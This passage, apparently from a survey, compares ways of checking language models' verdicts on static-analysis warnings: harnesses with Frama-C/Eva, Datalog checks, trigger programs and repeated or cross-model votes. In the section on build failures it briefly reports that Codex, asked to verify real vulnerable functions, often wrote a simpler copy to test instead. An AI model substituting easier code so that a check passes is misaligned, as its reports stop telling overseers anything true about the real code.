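Li and colleagues take a stricter approach in Evident, their 2026 system for sorting warnings about kernel drivers. The model may not choose any numeric input that could affect the warning. It can only mark where an input enters:

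```c
x = abstract_value(x);
```

The software then gives `x` every value that its C type allows. The model builds the driver's surroundings, such as the objects it reads and the function pointers through which the kernel calls it, and chooses where to enter the call chain reported by the original detector. Starting further from the suspect line requires more set-up but preserves more of the program's own checks. A harness that starts close to the line skips checks made by earlier functions, so it can leave a false alarm in place, but it doesn't hide a bug.

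The analyser Frama-C/Eva examines the finished harness. It calculates a set of possible values for each variable that includes every value the variable can really have, and possibly some that it can't. If none of them causes the reported error, the error can't occur in the harness. Before accepting this result, Evident makes three checks:

- **Input range:** each numeric input must still have its full range when the driver code starts. In one harness, the model had correctly marked an index as unrestricted but then added a bounds check before the call, which removed the very values that the warning concerned.
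- **Sink reachability:** the analysis must reach the suspect operation. One model built an object with the wrong layout, and the analysis stopped at an invalid memory access before it got there.
- **Path reachability:** the harness must not bypass an intermediate step of the reported data flow and still reach a later one. One model left a function pointer empty, so the driver used a fallback route to the suspect line.

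The first check would reject the assumption n ≥ 0 in the harness for `copy_body`. If a harness fails to compile or fails a check, the model receives the error message and tries again. Evident dismisses a warning only if the harness passes all three checks and Eva rules out the reported error. In every other case, including when the analysis does not finish, the warning stays on the list for human review.

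### Results on 200 driver warnings

Evident ran on the 200 Android warnings described earlier.

| Model writing the harness | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 | 47 |

With GPT-5.5, Evident handled 142 of the 200 warnings (71%) correctly. BugLens handled 76.5% correctly with the same model, but it dismissed 14 real bugs that Evident kept. Evident left 25 more false alarms than BugLens for people to review. At ten minutes per alarm, the time Tencent's reviewers need, reviewing them would take about four hours, though kernel warnings may well take longer.

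With a weaker model, Evident mostly left more cases undecided rather than wrongly dismissing more of them. With every model, it dismissed 64–68% of the false alarms on which it reached a verdict.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the design to measure their effect. When GPT-5.5 could choose the input values and no checks followed, the system dismissed 116 false alarms but also nine real bugs. In eight cases, the model had chosen too narrow a range. Requiring full ranges reduced the number of real bugs dismissed to one, and the three checks caught the mistake behind it.

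With the full system and GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms remained. In 22 cases the harness contained the necessary information, but Eva wasn't precise enough to use it. In 21, a simplified stand-in for a called function left out a guarantee that the real function provides. Nine were due to missing checks from the callers and four to badly built objects. (Some had more than one cause.)

Losing none of 40 bugs is a strong result for a small sample, but by the calculation used earlier for false alarms, the true loss rate could still be about 7%. Nearly all the bugs also came from one detector's warnings about two groups of drivers. The researchers had developed the three checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different model wrote those harnesses. The checks look for known mistakes and don't prove that a harness preserves every dangerous execution. For example, they would miss an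 invented relation between two inputs that each keep their full range.

### Turning a model's reasoning into logical statements

Some answers, such as an explanation of why two versions of a program behave identically, are hard to express as a harness. Sistla and colleagues translate such explanations into Datalog, a logic language in which a program consists of facts and rules. A model first answers the question and collects the relevant code. In response to a second request, it writes facts using a fixed vocabulary. For the example program, one fact might be `flow("n", 8, "n", 9)`, meaning that the value of `n` at line 8 reaches `n` at line 9. The logic engine Soufflé then checks whether the conclusion follows from the facts.

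Two programs count as equivalent only if every variable of interest at the end of one has an equivalent counterpart in the other. The rules compare how each program computes a value and which conditions control it. They treat functions as unknown, so two calls are equivalent only if the function names match and the arguments are equivalent.

This strictness exposed some wrong answers. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled two programs equivalent based on the assumption that `has_value()` always returns the opposite of `IsEmpty()`, which wasn't true in that code. The logic engine worked without that assumption and rejected the answer.

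The model answered 20 equivalence questions, 12 correctly and eight incorrectly. The logic check confirmed nine of the correct answers and caught six of the wrong ones. It failed to verify the other three correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten as `if` and `else` branches, because the vocabulary couldn't express why the two forms do the same thing. The check accepted the other two wrong answers, both of which called equivalent programs different.

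These numbers overstate how well the check works. It returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs, and a program that always gave that answer would have caught the same six errors. The check did better than such a program only on the three pairs it correctly confirmed as equivalent.

A larger gap concerns the facts themselves. A complete proof needs two steps:

code ⇒ the model's facts, and the model's facts ⇒ conclusion

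Sistla and colleagues check only the second step and leave the first to future work. If a model repeated the mistake in answer B and wrote `flow("n", 9, "n", 8)`, Soufflé would accept it as a premise. A parser-based order check could reject this particular fact, so the two methods would complement each other.

The same method tested explanations of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. People judged 88 of 100 explanations valid, but the logic check confirmed only 18 of them, mostly because the model left out necessary facts. Running the translation five times and merging the facts raised the number to 36, with at least one confirmed explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs, and no invalid explanation passed.

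Each additional translation could introduce a false fact, and the logic check would miss one that is consistent with the other facts. The researchers still consider merging safe in practice because it only fills gaps and the check would catch inconsistencies.

### Keeping an answer within the limits of a conservative analysis

A conservative analysis can limit a model's answer without a harness. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Understanding in Pointer Analysis using Large Language Models*, propose this for pointer analysis, which works out what each pointer in a program may refer to. Traditional methods such as Andersen's algorithm return a set that is usually too large but is meant to include every real possibility. If A(p) is this set for a pointer p and M(p) is the model's answer, the pipeline keeps only what the two have in common:

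M(p) ∩ A(p)

Suppose the analysis finds three functions that a driver's function pointer could call: `put_a`, `put_b` and `put_c`. If the model names `put_a` and `put_x`, the pipeline discards `put_x`. But if the driver can also call `put_b`, the result is still wrong, because intersecting the two sets can't restore a function the model left out. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that a missing fact can cause later analyses to miss bugs or report false ones. Their paper sets out a plan but doesn't test it.

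The same principle applies to numbers. The range given earlier for `n` on line 4, −2^31 to 64, rules out answer C but not answer D. If a model claimed that `n` is always between 0 and 64 there, that claim would also fit within the earlier range, and accepting it would hide the overflow.

The pipeline can therefore reasonably use the limits to reject claims that something can happen. It can accept a claim that something can't happen only if the conservative analysis itself rules it out.

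### Programs that trigger the bug

The most direct way to confirm answer D is to run the code:

```c
int main(void) {
    handle("-1", "hello");
    return 0;
}
```

AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that adds checks to memory accesses, stops this program at the call to `memcpy`. The program ends normally with "100" in place of "-1". This refutes answer C, because C specifies the exact input. The added checks matter most for small overruns, such as the single extra element in the audio driver, because the program may otherwise keep running without a visible error.

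In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) compared repeated verdicts and also had language models write trigger programs as independent evidence about alerts. A validity check rejected every trigger program aimed at a false alarm. They conclude that a valid trigger is strong evidence of a real flaw.

A crash without such a check is weaker evidence, because the test program may have caused it. A test could call `copy_body` with a ten-byte array and n = 50. The copy would overrun the array, but the fault would be in the test, since `handle` always supplies 64 bytes. A model could also paste `copy_body` into its test and leave out line 3. A valid trigger has to run the original code, fail at the reported place for the reported reason, and use only inputs the real program could receive.

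Trigger programs also help with older benchmarks, which a model may remember, because a valid crash is good evidence whether or not the model recognised the program being tested. Klieber and colleagues removed the identifying details from test cases in the Juliet collection and found that o4-mini could still often identify them, so its verdicts on those cases may come partly from memory.

Failure to produce a crash shows much less. The model may not have tried −1, or it may have failed to build the objects that a driver needs. Trying every input is rarely possible. A fast computer could test all 2^32 values of `n` in `copy_body`, but a second integer parameter would make 2^64 combinations, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion runs per second.

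Symbolic execution covers more inputs per run by following each path with unknown values and using a solver to find which inputs lead there. In *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a model writes a harness for KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. If KLEE doesn't reach the suspect line, the model receives the names of the functions that ran and revises the harness. If KLEE triggers the bug, it returns the exact inputs. If it reaches the line but 15 further revisions don't trigger the bug, the system classifies the warning as a likely false positive. That classification may help in deciding what to review first, but it isn't enough reason to discard a warning.

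| Result | Establishes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid crash | The bug exists | Whether an attacker can exploit it |
| No crash | The tested inputs caused no detected error | All other inputs |
| Violation in a harness | The code can fail with these values | Whether the real callers can supply them |
| Proof for a harness | No failure under the harness's assumptions | Everything those assumptions exclude |

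### Build failures, time limits and isolation

Provers and test runs need code that compiles, and model-written harnesses often don't. Amusuo and colleagues asked Codex, a general coding agent, to write harnesses for 57 functions with known vulnerabilities, and only 31.6% compiled and tested the intended function. Codex often failed to compile or verify the real code and wrote a simpler copy to test instead. A proof about such a copy can succeed without establishing anything about the original. *AutoSOUP* uses ordinary programs to confirm that each harness compiles and calls the right function, and 93% of its harnesses for the same functions were valid.

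Building code with its real configuration can also settle questions that are hard to answer from the source. In one of the Android warnings, the suspect branch depended on an option that was switched off in the analysed kernel. Evident compiles its harness with that kernel's settings, so Eva could establish that the branch never runs.

Time limits are less of a problem for established harnesses, which are usually small. In the study by Kolyakov and colleagues, 1,896 of the 2,005 set-ups finished within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, and half of those that finished took about 0.6 seconds or less. Another 52 finished with higher limits. Of the 57 that never finished, 25 ran out of time and 29 ran out of memory.

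Kernel drivers take longer. Evident begins with a quick analysis of up to three minutes and, if this times out, repeats it with simpler settings. Once a quick run succeeds, Evident tries a more precise one, which can take another 15 minutes, and keeps the quick result if the precise run times out. Each warning took about ten minutes on average, and writing the harness with GPT-5.5 cost about $0.50.

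A pipeline should record build failures and timeouts separately from verdicts. If it counts "no violation reported" as "safe", it will dismiss a real bug when compilation fails or memory runs out.

Test runs also need isolation, because both the generated program and the code under test may do damage. A trigger program is written to corrupt memory, and model-written code may delete files or contact other machines. Kolyakov and colleagues ran each proof in its own Docker container, which separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the machine. For test runs, the container should have no network access, no passwords or keys, and only a disposable copy of the source. Containers share the host's kernel, so a virtual machine is safer for hostile code and necessary for tests that may crash the kernel.

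Using a prover doesn't remove this risk. The prover analyses the code without running it, but the build that comes first may run scripts from the project or from newly installed packages, so the build should run in the same isolated environment. The pipeline should also take its verdict from the prover's or sanitizer's own report rather than search the program's printed output for a word such as "passed", which a harness can print without testing anything.

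## Asking the same question several times

In an agreement test, the pipeline sends the model the same question several times and compares the answers. The test doesn't need a harness or code that compiles.

### From repeated answers to one verdict

Each run should start in a new session, because a model that sees its earlier answer in the prompt may repeat it. The pipeline also has to bypass any cache that would return a stored answer to a repeated prompt. After k runs, the pipeline combines the answers into a verdict by majority vote, by a threshold that requires a fixed number of votes (such as four out of five), or by unanimity. Thresholds and unanimity leave some alerts without a verdict, so the developer has to decide how the pipeline handles them.

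GPTScan, the smart-contract analyser, used a prompt that resembles this test. The prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to imagine answering five times in the background and return the most frequent answer. This may or may not improve the answer, but the model still writes only one response, which doesn't show whether five real answers would have differed.

Let p be the probability that a single run is wrong about an alert. If the runs' errors are independent, the number of wrong verdicts follows a binomial distribution. For an odd number of runs, a majority vote is wrong with probability

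P(majority wrong) = Σ C(k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(k−i), summed from i = (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k runs. For a threshold of t votes, the sum starts at t instead. Under unanimity, the pipeline accepts a verdict if all runs are right or all are wrong:

P(accepted) = (1 − p)^k + p^k

P(wrong, if accepted) = p^k / ((1 − p)^k + p^k)

Suppose a single run is wrong 10.8% of the time. With five runs, the formulas give an error rate of 1.1% for the majority vote and about 0.003% for unanimous verdicts. At that last rate, a pipeline could dismiss alerts with little risk.

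### Easy alerts and hard alerts

The formulas assume that every alert is equally difficult. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 alerts are easy, with an error rate of 2% per run, and 100 are hard, with an error rate of 90%. A single run then gets 18 easy and 90 hard alerts wrong, which is again 10.8%. Five runs give these results on average:

| Five verdicts | Easy alerts | Hard alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
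| All correct | 814 | 0 | 814 |
| Split | 86 | 41 | 127 |
| All wrong | 0 | 59 | 59 |

Of the 873 unanimous verdicts the pipeline accepts, 59 (6.8%) are wrong, more than 2,000 times the rate the formula predicted. A majority vote has an error rate of 9.9%, hardly better than a single run. A vote usually returns the answer the model gives most often, so it corrects nearly all the mistakes on easy alerts but raises the number of wrong verdicts on hard ones from 90 to 99. In the LLMSAN experiments, too, a vote over five answers removed fewer false paths than a single reasoned answer.

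For any particular alert, the runs in this example are independent. Their errors are correlated only across the whole set, because every run has trouble with the same alerts. If p_a is the error rate for alert a and p̄ is the average, the correlation between two runs' errors is

ρ = Var(p_a) / (p̄ (1 − p̄))

In the example ρ is 0.72. A standard formula converts this to an effective number of independent runs:

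k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) ρ)

Averaging five runs therefore reduces random variation about as much as averaging 1.3 independent ones. The formula describes averaging, so it's a rough guide to a vote's value and doesn't give the vote's error rate.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a different task, rough numerical estimation. With the effects of the question and the run removed, the errors of two answers from one model were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032). Across questions, the correlation was 0.906, which makes 30 answers from the same model equivalent to 1.1 independent ones.

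An agreement test thus measures how stable an answer is, which is evidence that the answer is correct only where the model's errors vary from run to run. The test has some value in the example, since hard alerts make up 32% of the split votes but only 10% of the whole set. A developer with a labelled sample can also check whether the runs share mistakes. At an average error rate of 10.8%, independent runs would be unanimous on only 565 alerts, so the actual count of 873 is a clear sign that they do.

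A large share of the answers that a model gives consistently can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. Agreement was always a positive but weak predictor of correctness. On multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower average agreement (82% compared with 89%) but slightly higher accuracy (52% compared with 48%).

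Using a larger model may not reduce errors that repeat across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined wrong answers that a model repeated in all of 15 further samples. In two model families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A detector based on variation between samples did about as well as guessing on the repeated errors, and sometimes worse, which was almost inevitable because those errors don't vary. The questions were about trivia and science, so the trend may differ for code.

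### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

The same prompt can give different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. This happens because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard double precision, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) equals 0, because rounding the sum in brackets removes the 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on the device and the memory layout. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the model then continues the answer from that token.

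*Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026) tested models twice on identical inputs at this setting. Between 0% and 3.5% of their yes-or-no verdicts changed, depending on the model and the kind of input. A pipeline that needs a reproducible record should therefore store the answers rather than regenerate them.

Temperature 0 is also a poor setting for an agreement test. As the randomness disappears, the error rate for each alert approaches either 0 or 1, so ρ approaches 1 and repeated runs provide little more information than a single run. Nearly every vote will be unanimous because the setting suppresses the variation that the test is supposed to measure. A higher temperature restores the variation but can also cause mistakes that the model wouldn't otherwise make.

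### Variation and agreement in code analysis

Wu and colleagues scanned the Pillow library ten times. Their system judged the candidate calls in 1,345 batches, and the 509 candidates that switched between "buggy" and "false positive" were concentrated in 153 of them. Switches were strongly correlated within a batch (0.71) and practically uncorrelated between batches. A batch thus behaves partly like a single decision, so several agreeing verdicts from the same batch shouldn't count as separate votes.

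Developers later fixed 21 vulnerabilities in the version of Pillow used in those scans, five of which were among the candidates the model saw. The ten runs together reported four of the five, but a typical run reported only one. A rule that required all ten runs to report a bug would therefore have missed at least three of the four. For finding bugs, it makes more sense to keep everything that any run reports and test it afterwards. On average, three runs found 76% of the places that the ten runs reported between them, and five runs found 86%.

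Outputs vary more on other code tasks. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, the most common verdict accounted for 70% to 86% of runs, depending on the model and the version of the pipeline. The most consistent combination gave the same verdict in all ten runs for only 11 of 26 prompts. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), models labeled tests that pass and fail unpredictably, and up to 25% of the labels differed between two repetitions. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples made GPT-4o's labels at least twice as variable as the other prompts did. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* concludes from its inconsistent results that a single run shouldn't be trusted on its own.

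Several runs may not be enough either. The benchmark *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* contains a small web application with this function:

```js
function dbQuery(sql) {
  console.log("Query:", sql);
  return [];
}
```

Five configurations of Claude models examined the application five times each, and all 25 runs reported SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. There is no database to attack, because `dbQuery` only prints the text it receives and returns an empty list. The code looks vulnerable because it builds a query from the user's input and passes it to `dbQuery`.

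All 25 runs also reported SQL injection in another application, where the code does send the user's text to a database. Snyk's analyser had missed this one, which the company considers a likely gap in its product. An agreement test gives the false report and this probable bug the same perfect score. The false report is a stable error, like the package names that models invent on every repeat, and checking what `dbQuery` does is the only way to catch it.

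### What to do with split votes

The treatment of split votes can change a method's measured performance even if the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model judges 100 real bugs and 100 false alarms five times each:

| | All five say "bug" | Split | All five say "false alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 85 | 12 | 3 |
| False alarms | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The pipeline's developer can then report any of these results:

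| Treatment of split votes | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep for human review | 97% | 80% |
| Dismiss | 85% | 95% |
| Count as errors | 85% | 80% |
| Leave out of the calculation | 97% | 94% |

Leaving out the alerts with split votes appears to give the best results, but 27 of the 200 alerts then have no verdict, and they are probably the difficult ones. A published recall or specificity means little unless the paper also reports how many votes were split and how they were handled.

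Keeping the split votes is safer for a pipeline that dismisses alerts. *VulnSAGE* (2026), which judges alerts from facts about the program's structure, has a separate "uncertain" outcome for alerts without enough support.

In *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026), which combined verdicts from several LLM-based agents, the results depended heavily on the voting rule. The standard rule flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable code, and about half of its reports were correct. Weighted voting flagged 37.7% of the vulnerable code and 35.3% of the safe code, so it barely distinguished between the two.

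### Weighing the reasoning behind each verdict

Klieber and colleagues tested two ways of using repeated runs to sort alerts. The first, a consistency check, tests whether the runs agree. In the second, reasoning evaluation, the model then reads the reasoning from each run and chooses a verdict.

In reasoning evaluation, a model reads the explanations from all the runs and can choose a verdict that only a minority of them reached. Suppose that four of five runs call the example program safe because line 3 rejects lengths above 64, and the fifth points out that −1 passes this test. A majority vote would dismiss the bug. A model that reads all five explanations can try −1 on line 3 and confirm that the fifth is right. It could also accept the other four explanations, since the same model wrote them. Hao and colleagues found in 2023 that letting a model check its own consistency was too unreliable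 for static analysis, though current models may be better at it. The audits in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* show that a correct verdict sometimes comes with fabricated reasoning, so a model that judges verdicts by their explanations could also reject a correct one.

The tests covered three collections of programs: Juliet, SV-COMP (from a competition for verification tools) and FormAI (programs written by language models). Three mid-tier reasoning models, o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, reached a recall of at least 98% and a specificity of at least 94.8% on every collection. The consistency check alone was enough for these results on Juliet and SV-COMP, while the FormAI figures come from both methods together.

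Klieber and colleagues define recall as the share of real bugs that the tool flags as needing repair or manual attention. This wording suggests that alerts with inconsistent verdicts go to a person. If so, a real bug with a split vote counts toward recall, and the 98% recall figure includes bugs that some runs dismissed. A false alarm with a split vote counts against specificity, because the tool hasn't dismissed it. On this reading, at most 5.2% of the false alarms had split votes, so the high recall didn't come from sending most of the alerts to people.

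The Juliet results are the weakest evidence because o4-mini may have memorized the test cases. Memorization is a particular problem for a consistency check, since a memorized verdict is likely to be the same in every run. In a further experiment with flipped verdicts, Klieber and colleagues found what they consider inconclusive evidence that o4-mini reasons about the Juliet programs instead of merely repeating memorized answers.

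The researchers therefore base their claims about new code mainly on FormAI, which they labelled by hand. They haven't published the labels, so no model can have learned them in training, but other researchers can't check them either. In a few cases the model's verdict differed from the label, and its explanation convinced the researchers that the label was wrong. Correcting such labels is reasonable, but if the researchers recheck only the labels that differ from the model's verdicts, any mistake they share with the model will stay in the labels and count as a correct verdict.

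The results may not carry over to large programs. Filters that relied on GPT-5.5, a newer model, discarded more than a quarter of the confirmed Android driver bugs, and plain prompts did poorly at Tencent even with a majority vote. Neither experiment used Klieber and colleagues' methods, so comparing the methods on the same alerts would be more informative.

### Using scores to dismiss false alarms

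A model can also return a score instead of a vote. Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a score from 0 (the analyser is certainly wrong) to 10 (it is certainly right). The pipeline dismissed every finding that scored below a chosen threshold. The main test used 403 findings (275 real weaknesses and 128 false alarms) from the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of Java test cases.

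The researchers looked for the highest threshold at which a model dismissed no real weakness. They then repeated the test with five runs per finding and combined those runs into one result.

| Model | False alarms dismissed, one run | Five runs | Threshold for five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 80 | 6 |
| Phi-4 | 75 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73 | 80 | 3 |

Repeating the question took five times as much work as asking it once and removed between one and seven more false alarms. This small gain may not be due to repetition alone, because the single run used temperature 0 and the repeated runs used 0.7.

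The thresholds missed no weaknesses because the researchers used the correct labels to choose them, which a pipeline working on new code can't do. The best thresholds also changed when Wagner and colleagues tested 114 findings from a real software project. All three models did best at a threshold of 2, where GPT-4o still dismissed one of the 49 real weaknesses. It would have dismissed at least that one at its benchmark threshold of 6. At a threshold of 2, Phi-4 dismissed 22 of the 65 false alarms (34%) and no real weaknesses.

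In the study, combining the three models and dismissing a finding if any one of them did so gave a larger gain. On the benchmark, this removed about 79% of the false alarms, compared with 62.5% for the best single model. (The paper gives both 78.9% and 102 of 128, but 78.9% corresponds to 101.) This rule is the opposite of an agreement test because it benefits when the models differ. But it also adds up their mistakes, so if each model wrongly dismissed a different 1% of real bugs, the combination would lose 3%.

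### Asking different models

Using different models instead of repeating one helps only if the models fail on different alerts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. Those ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, in line with the formula for k_eff. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In the numerical estimation study, the correlation between different models was 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

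Adding more models doesn't remove the shared part of the error. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which each model's performance on a question depends partly on a common factor and partly on chance. If every model has an error rate e, and the common factor accounts for a share s of the variation, the error rate of a very large majority vote approaches

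Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e = 10% and s = 0.5, the limit is about 3.5%. With independent errors it would be zero.

A vote can also be less accurate than the models voting. Suppose three models each make 20 mistakes on 100 alerts, and exactly two models share each mistake. Those two outvote the third every time, so the vote makes 30 mistakes. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority vote has an error rate at most twice the average of its voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting does not identify which one.

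When all the models answer a question wrongly, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found such questions in open-ended mathematics and code. Estimates of how common these questions are, based on the correlation between pairs of models, were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Selecting models for diversity helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), more diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

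Results on whether models make the same mistakes seem to conflict. On the law questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But Tan and colleagues found that, of the errors Qwen2.5-14B made consistently, Llama3.1-70B also made only 9.6% consistently. The form of the answer probably explains part of the difference. Tan and colleagues' questions allowed any wrong answer, while a multiple-choice test offers only a few. When the verdict is either "bug" or "false alarm", only one answer is wrong, so two models that are both wrong always agree. Also comparing the line, path and input that the models report can reveal differences between their errors.

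In code analysis, running a new model from the same company may add little more than rerunning the old one. Wu and colleagues found that one GPT-5 mini scan of Pillow covered 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, while two GPT-5 mini scans overlapped by 79%. Models from other companies differed much more. On the same candidates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 8 findings and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 36, compared with an average of 134 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers didn't test which of these findings were real, so the differences don't show which model is most accurate.

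Agreement that something is absent calls for particular caution. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched company filings for certain loan conditions. When all four reported a condition, independent model readers confirmed it in 138 of 140 sampled filings. When all four reported none, the readers found one in 16 of 220. None of these 16 misses came from the systems simply overlooking a clause they had been shown.

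When a pipeline asks several models whether code is safe, they can all make the same mistake because they usually receive the same excerpt. If the excerpt leaves out the line where another function changes a length after it is checked, every model may say that a copy using that length is safe. Asking more models about the same excerpt won't supply the missing line.

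## Asking different questions whose answers must agree

In a contradiction test, the pipeline sends a model different questions whose answers must agree and checks the answers for conflicts. As with answer C, a second question can expose a mistake that the model makes every time it answers the first.

Checking whether a model's answers to different questions agree doesn't require knowing the right answer beforehand. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for tasks where people can't judge whether a model is right. They found GPT-4 forecasts in which a sports record improved and later got worse, which a record can't do.

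### From a relation to a rule

The developer first chooses questions with logically linked answers. The pipeline then asks each question in a separate session, and a program compares the answers by a fixed rule. Software testers call this metamorphic testing and have used it since 1998 on programs whose correct output is hard to determine. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the link between questions and answers as

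R_in(x_1, …, x_n) ⇒ R_out(f(x_1), …, f(x_n))

Here x_1 to x_n are the questions and f(x) is the model's answer to question x. If the questions are related by R_in, the answers must be related by R_out. For example, if x_2 is the exact opposite of x_1, one answer must be "yes" and the other "no".

The answers need a fixed form, such as "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", or a list of function names. Comparing free text usually requires another model, which can make its own mistakes. "Cannot tell" shouldn't count as a conflict with "yes" or "no".

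### Relations that suit code

These relations all apply to the example program:

| Relation | Questions | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Can `parse_len` return a negative number? Is its result always zero or more? | the same answer to both |
| Callers and callees | Which functions does `handle` call? Which functions call `copy_body`? | `copy_body` is in the first list, but `handle` is not in the second |
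| Symmetry | May `dst` point to the same memory as `src`? May `src` point to the same memory as `dst`? | different answers |
| Transitivity | Must line 8 run before line 9 can? Must line 9 run before line 4 can? Must line 8 run before line 4 can? | yes, yes, no |
| Renaming | Can the `memcpy` call overflow? Can it still do so if `copy_body` is called `f1`? | different answers |
| Reordering | Can the `memcpy` call overflow? Can it still do so if lines 7 and 8 change places? | different answers |

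Replacing "always" with "never" does not negate a question. The right answer to both "Does line 4 always overflow?" and "Does line 4 never overflow?" is "no", because whether the line overflows depends on the header.

"May point to the same memory" is symmetric but not transitive. After `q = flag ? p : r`, the pointer `q` may point to the same memory as `p` or the same memory as `r`, even if `p` and `r` always point to different arrays. "Can run before" isn't transitive either:

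```c
1  if (ready)  open_log();
2  load();
3  if (!ready) report_error();
```

`open_log` can run before `load`, and `load` can run before `report_error`. But if `ready` doesn't change, no run includes both `open_log` and `report_error`. The questions in the table are therefore about whether one line *must* run before another.

Questions about order can also reveal a bias. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports that models answered "before" more often than "after". Cho and colleagues asked three older models to name the relation between two people or things in a text. When the researchers swapped the two in a one-way relation, such as "son of", the models should have given the opposite relation, but they failed to do so in 80% of the tests.

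Questions about a single run can also have answers that must agree. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) tests whether a model can predict if a line runs, what value a variable then has, which line comes next, and what the program outputs. Its scoring requires known answers, but a pipeline without them can ask the same questions and check the model's answers against each other. If a model answers that line 4 doesn't run for a header of 100, but also that line 4 comes straight after line 3 in the same run, at least one answer is wrong.

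Renaming identifiers checks whether a verdict depends on what the code does or on the names in it. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) rewrote known bugs without changing the programs' behaviour. Renaming identifiers and adding nested conditions reduced the models' success at repair the most. Renaming affected Claude 3.7 especially strongly, probably because the original names helped it recall solutions from its training data. When the rewrite moves statements, as in the last row of the table, the checking program has to convert the line numbers before comparing the answers.

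Other relations use edits that deliberately change the program's behaviour. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026) tests static analysers with three relations. The warnings should stay the same after a harmless rewrite, shrink to a subset after a repair, and grow after an edit that adds a flaw. *CIVER* (2026) applies a similar principle to code reviews by models, where a finding should change a lot after a repair of the claimed defect and hardly at all after unrelated edits.

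In the example program, changing line 3 to `if (n < 0 || n > 64) return;` should make answer D disappear. But a false finding can also pass this test. A model that reports SQL injection in the function that only prints its queries may well stop reporting it once the code uses a standard protection. The test would then show that the finding depends on the claimed cause, even though that cause was never dangerous.

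### What to do with a conflict

Suppose a model answers that `parse_len` never returns a negative number and, in another session, that `handle` must guard against a −1 from `parse_len`. The conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong, and sometimes both are. If two yes-or-no questions are exact opposites, a conflict means exactly one answer is wrong, because two wrong answers would be consistent with each other and pass the test.

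The simplest response is to drop both answers. This removes the false claim about `parse_len`, but it also removes the true and useful warning about `handle`. A pipeline that sorts alerts must then keep the alert, because it no longer has a valid reason to dismiss it.

Asking again provides a third answer, but it will probably support the wrong answer if the model usually misreads the code. *ChatGPT Inaccuracy Mitigation during Technical Report Understanding* (2024) acknowledges this problem in its own use of follow-up questions. This method loses a correct answer if the follow-up answers don't repeat it, and adds support to any wrong answer they repeat.

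Program analysis can settle some conflicts. Running `parse_len("-1")` returns −1, which refutes the first answer. An analyser's failure to find a bug is much weaker evidence. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) had a model rewrite functions in vulnerable JavaScript packages while keeping the vulnerability, to see whether the analyser CodeQL still reported it. If CodeQL misses the vulnerability after the rewrite, it would also miss it in code originally written that way. When a model reports a bug that an analyser doesn't, the pipeline should therefore keep the report for further testing.

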